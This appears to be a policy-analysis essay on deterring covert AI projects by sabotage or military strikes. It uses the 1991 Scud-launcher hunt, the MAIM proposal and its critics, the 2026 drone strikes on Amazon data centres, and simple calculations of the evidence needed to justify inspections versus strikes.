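Waiting is better only if s, the probability that the facility has not moved, is above 0.84. At the quiet relocation rate of 5 per cent a month, the state can wait a little over three months. Once the operator learns of the suspicion and the rate rises to 20 per cent a day, the state has about 21 hours. There would be no such deadline if the facility couldn't move. If stopping the project were worth only 10 units, however, the state should never strike on even odds.

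### The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition spent weeks trying to bomb the mobile truck launchers from which Iraq fired many of its Scuds, ballistic missiles of Soviet design. Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel on 18 January and at Saudi Arabia on 20 January. According to the US Department of Defense, leaders in Washington worried about the diplomatic and political effects, while most senior air commanders saw little military threat. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the US Air Force in the region, called the Scud "a lousy weapon". The coalition still diverted considerable resources to the hunt.

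Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, most of them in the first three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. That is about 29 sorties for each of the 86 missiles that, by GulfLINK's count, Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

American satellites detected launches by their heat, so the hunters had fresh information about where a launcher had just been. The crew then drove off. The Pentagon said a launcher could be five miles (8 km) away within ten minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports. The area in which it might be grows with the square of the delay:

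area = π × (speed × delay)²

| Minutes after launch | Farthest the launcher could be | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 km | 200 sq km |
| 20 | 16 km | 800 sq km |
| 30 | 24 km | 1,800 sq km |
| 60 | 48 km | 7,300 sq km |

Launchers can't drive everywhere, so the true areas were smaller. But crews camouflaged their launchers and often moved them at night, and Iraq spread sophisticated decoys around the region, according to SOF News' *Desert Storm*.

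Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. PBS concludes that nobody can confirm that fixed-wing aircraft destroyed even one. Most of the attacks hit something, but most or all of what they hit now seems to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which looked the same as launchers on radar and infrared sensors. The official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), as the Defense Department cites it, reached the same conclusion about all of the roughly 100 claimed kills. UN inspectors who later worked in Iraq also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a launcher. Commandos may have done better. One team reportedly found nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman.

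The false reports of destroyed launchers are as worrying as the launchers that escaped. Pilots saw their targets explode, and commanders who believed them would have counted a hundred launchers destroyed when the true number may have been zero. A government that bombs a suspected data hall could also wrongly believe it had succeeded and stop looking for the real one.

Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and about one a day in the remaining 33. GulfLINK attributes the decline to the hunt, which is plausible because crews can't fire while hiding. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, and the launch figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. The hunt didn't stop the attacks. On 25 February, a Scud hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers.

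Harassment might slow a covert AI project in a similar way. If each move delayed the operator by two weeks, an 87-day training run would take 101 days with one move and 129 days with three. The delay would help a rival that needed a few weeks to prepare, but the operator would still get the model.

### What has changed since 1991

Roblin, in *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn't Easy*, points to better sensors, nearly instant data links and drones that can search large areas far more efficiently than a fighter jet. Arriving after 10 minutes instead of 30 cuts the area an aircraft must search to a ninth. Roblin still expects mobile launchers to be very hard to eliminate, and notes that North Korea has far more of them than Iraq did.

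The problem predates the Gulf War. Air attacks failed to silence Germany's V-weapons in the Second World War, and ground forces finally had to overrun the launch sites, according to secretaryrofdefenserock's *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. secretaryrofdefenserock draws on Kipphut, who concluded from the Gulf War that finding and destroying mobile launchers takes a lot of time and resources.

Faster aircraft would help less in a hunt for AI chips than in the hunt for Scuds. Each Scud launch revealed the launcher's position, and aircraft had only minutes to reach it. A covert cluster gives off steady heat and draws steady power, but may do neither while it is being moved. Hunters would have weeks to reach it, but they would have to find it without a launch flash.

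### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states use the threat of sabotage to keep one another from racing to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence, because sole control of it might let a country disarm its rivals, and losing control of it could endanger everyone.

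Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a threatened state would start with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation, because under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. The paper compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

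*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI projects and has enough capacity to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja think both conditions are met at present. They argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have poor security.

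That description fits the 237 MW Google campus in Omaha well, but it fits ten thousand chips in a 15 MW hall poorly. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given model requires. At the threefold yearly improvement that Rahman uses for current conditions, in less than three years a run that now takes all 199,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha would need only 10,000. More capable models will exist by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous. MAIM might therefore work against the first project to reach some capability and fail against smaller projects that reach it later.

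### Hidden projects and unclear red lines

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even a state that sees every large data centre may misjudge a rival's progress, because chips and buildings reveal little about new algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because much of its advance came from its design. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage the service, or it might overlook a breakthrough spread over several laboratories. A state that fears an attack may also strike first.

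Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They may well be right, and the danger is a good reason to want more transparency. But their reply doesn't resolve the narrower worry that a policy of sabotage needs better intelligence than states are likely to have.

Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped that the threat of sabotage would produce transparency, because a state could demand inspections in exchange for holding back. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because the threat has to be tied to a line that the threatening state can monitor, and it can't monitor the line until it gets the inspections. Threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, would avoid this problem but come closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to support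 the first threats and formal verification to take over gradually. This could work for large, visible campuses, but for covert sites states would have to rely on espionage alone.

The line itself is also unclear. Hendrycks gives the example of a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that developers will approach this point in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and that waiting until they reach it leaves almost no margin. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is much easier to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter, since no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence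 to take months or years, long enough for rivals to react.

The strongest point in these proposals is that states don't have to agree on the line in advance, because a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. But a cyberattack on a hidden cluster also tells the operator that someone has found it, and the operator can start moving it. The attacker then has to locate the site again before it can take the next step. It may therefore prefer to skip the warnings and hit hard the first time, which an escalation ladder is meant to avoid.

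### How much a successful attack would delay

An attack on a data centre destroys chips but may not destroy the model. MIRI notes that developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to their last good checkpoint. If the operator sends a checkpoint abroad every night, it loses at most a day's training in a missile strike, plus the time it takes to find other chips. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

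New chips would soon replace many of the lost ones. If a country's stock doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, deliveries that continue as planned would restore the old total in about eleven months. A country that had a million H100s before the attack would still have 100,000 immediately afterwards, ten times as many as the example cluster. Attacking the chip factories would delay the country for longer, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard the supply chain as fragile enough to block for months or years, but those factories also supply much of the world.

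They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a rival that must protect itself has less money for research, and one that continues after repeated warnings has shown its intentions. These are reasonable arguments for using sabotage to delay a rival. But a state that believes its survival is at stake may not settle for delay, and MIRI expects such a state to threaten broader punishment.

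*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports the case for MAIM. In its simplest model of the American–Chinese race, cooperation produces the most growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

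### Resilience as the alternative

RAND researchers have been the most persistent critics of the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

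Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and make their own systems hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. The premise is that a country has less reason to panic if it is confident it can survive an attack or a rival's breakthrough.

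Mazarr's approach is safer than MAIM if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects. It could be a poor choice if one country pulls far ahead in a few months. It would also make verification harder, because his protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. An inspector can't easily tell whether chips were hidden to protect them from missiles or to evade inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want projects left visible and exposed, and would treat heavy hardening as a sign of aggression. As a compromise between secrecy and openness, the missile treaties let launchers hide on patrol but kept them on a list. An AI agreement could similarly allow reinforced buildings and spare sites if the owner declared the chips in them.

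### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks of February. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

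The attack put two of the three parts of Amazon's UAE cloud region out of service. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The attack also disrupted banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reports. Iran struck again later, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that repairs were expected to take months. So a few drones can disable a large commercial site for a long time without destroying it.

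The drone strikes did much less damage to the sites' work. Amazon urged customers to move critical workloads out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Customers with copies elsewhere could carry on, as could an AI developer with a recent checkpoint. Hitting only the power supply might achieve even less. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

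The attacks are good evidence that huge data center campuses are vulnerable, and Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect these to become high-value targets. But the attacks are hardly any evidence about covert facilities. Iran knew where the buildings were and what they contained, and nobody had tried to hide them or had reason to build decoys. Within two days, Amazon had also published a description of the damage. An attacker that bombs a secret cluster would get no such confirmation, just as the pilots who thought they had destroyed Scud launchers got none.

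### How much proof a strike needs

American analysts have begun to discuss force against AI projects more openly. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommended that Washington rehearse a possible intervention against a Chinese effort to build human-level AI. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, goes further than the report by presenting this as a proposal for military strikes. But Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, told an online event that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes.

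The example at the start of this section gives a rough answer. Let B be the value of stopping the project, E the cost of any attack and C the extra cost of hitting an innocent site. An attack is worthwhile only if the probability that the accusation is right exceeds

(E + C) / (B + C)

For comparison, suppose that inspectors enter within a day, when 82 per cent of targets are still in place, and that a wrong inspection does 1 unit of harm through exposed secrets and lost goodwill.

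| Value of stopping the project | Probability needed for an inspection | Probability needed for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 14% |

A strike always needs much better evidence than an inspection, but fear lowers the standard for both. Suppose one suspicious building in fifty holds a secret project, and a surveillance method flags 90 per cent of the buildings that do and 10 per cent of those that don't. A flagged building then has about a 16 per cent chance of holding a project. That would be more than enough for an inspection. It would also be enough for a badly frightened government to bomb the building, although about five in six such strikes would hit a building with no secret project.

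A mistaken strike is harder to correct than a mistaken inspection. Inspectors who enter the wrong building can apologise and leave, but a strike on the wrong building may kill people and start a war, and the rubble may not show whether the attacker was right. Even an accurate strike can destroy evidence, as happened when the count of Iran's uranium was lost after the 2025 bombing. The draft agreement requires credible evidence for Protective Actions, but no council vote comes first, so an attacker would have to judge its own evidence.

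Fast inspections can reduce the incentive to attack. At the even odds used earlier, an immediate strike was worth 40 units. Assuming the host shuts the project down if inspectors find it, an inspection within a day is worth about the same, and one in which exit searches stop all removals after 12 hours is worth about 45. An inspection that takes five days to begin is worth only 18, so a government that trusted these numbers would strike rather than wait.

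All of this assumes the attacker can bear the retaliation. If E is as large as B, the formula requires a probability of 1 or more, so no evidence can justify a strike. This may be the normal case between nuclear powers. A government with an excellent tip but no right to inspect could then only publish what it knows or carry out sabotage small enough to deny.
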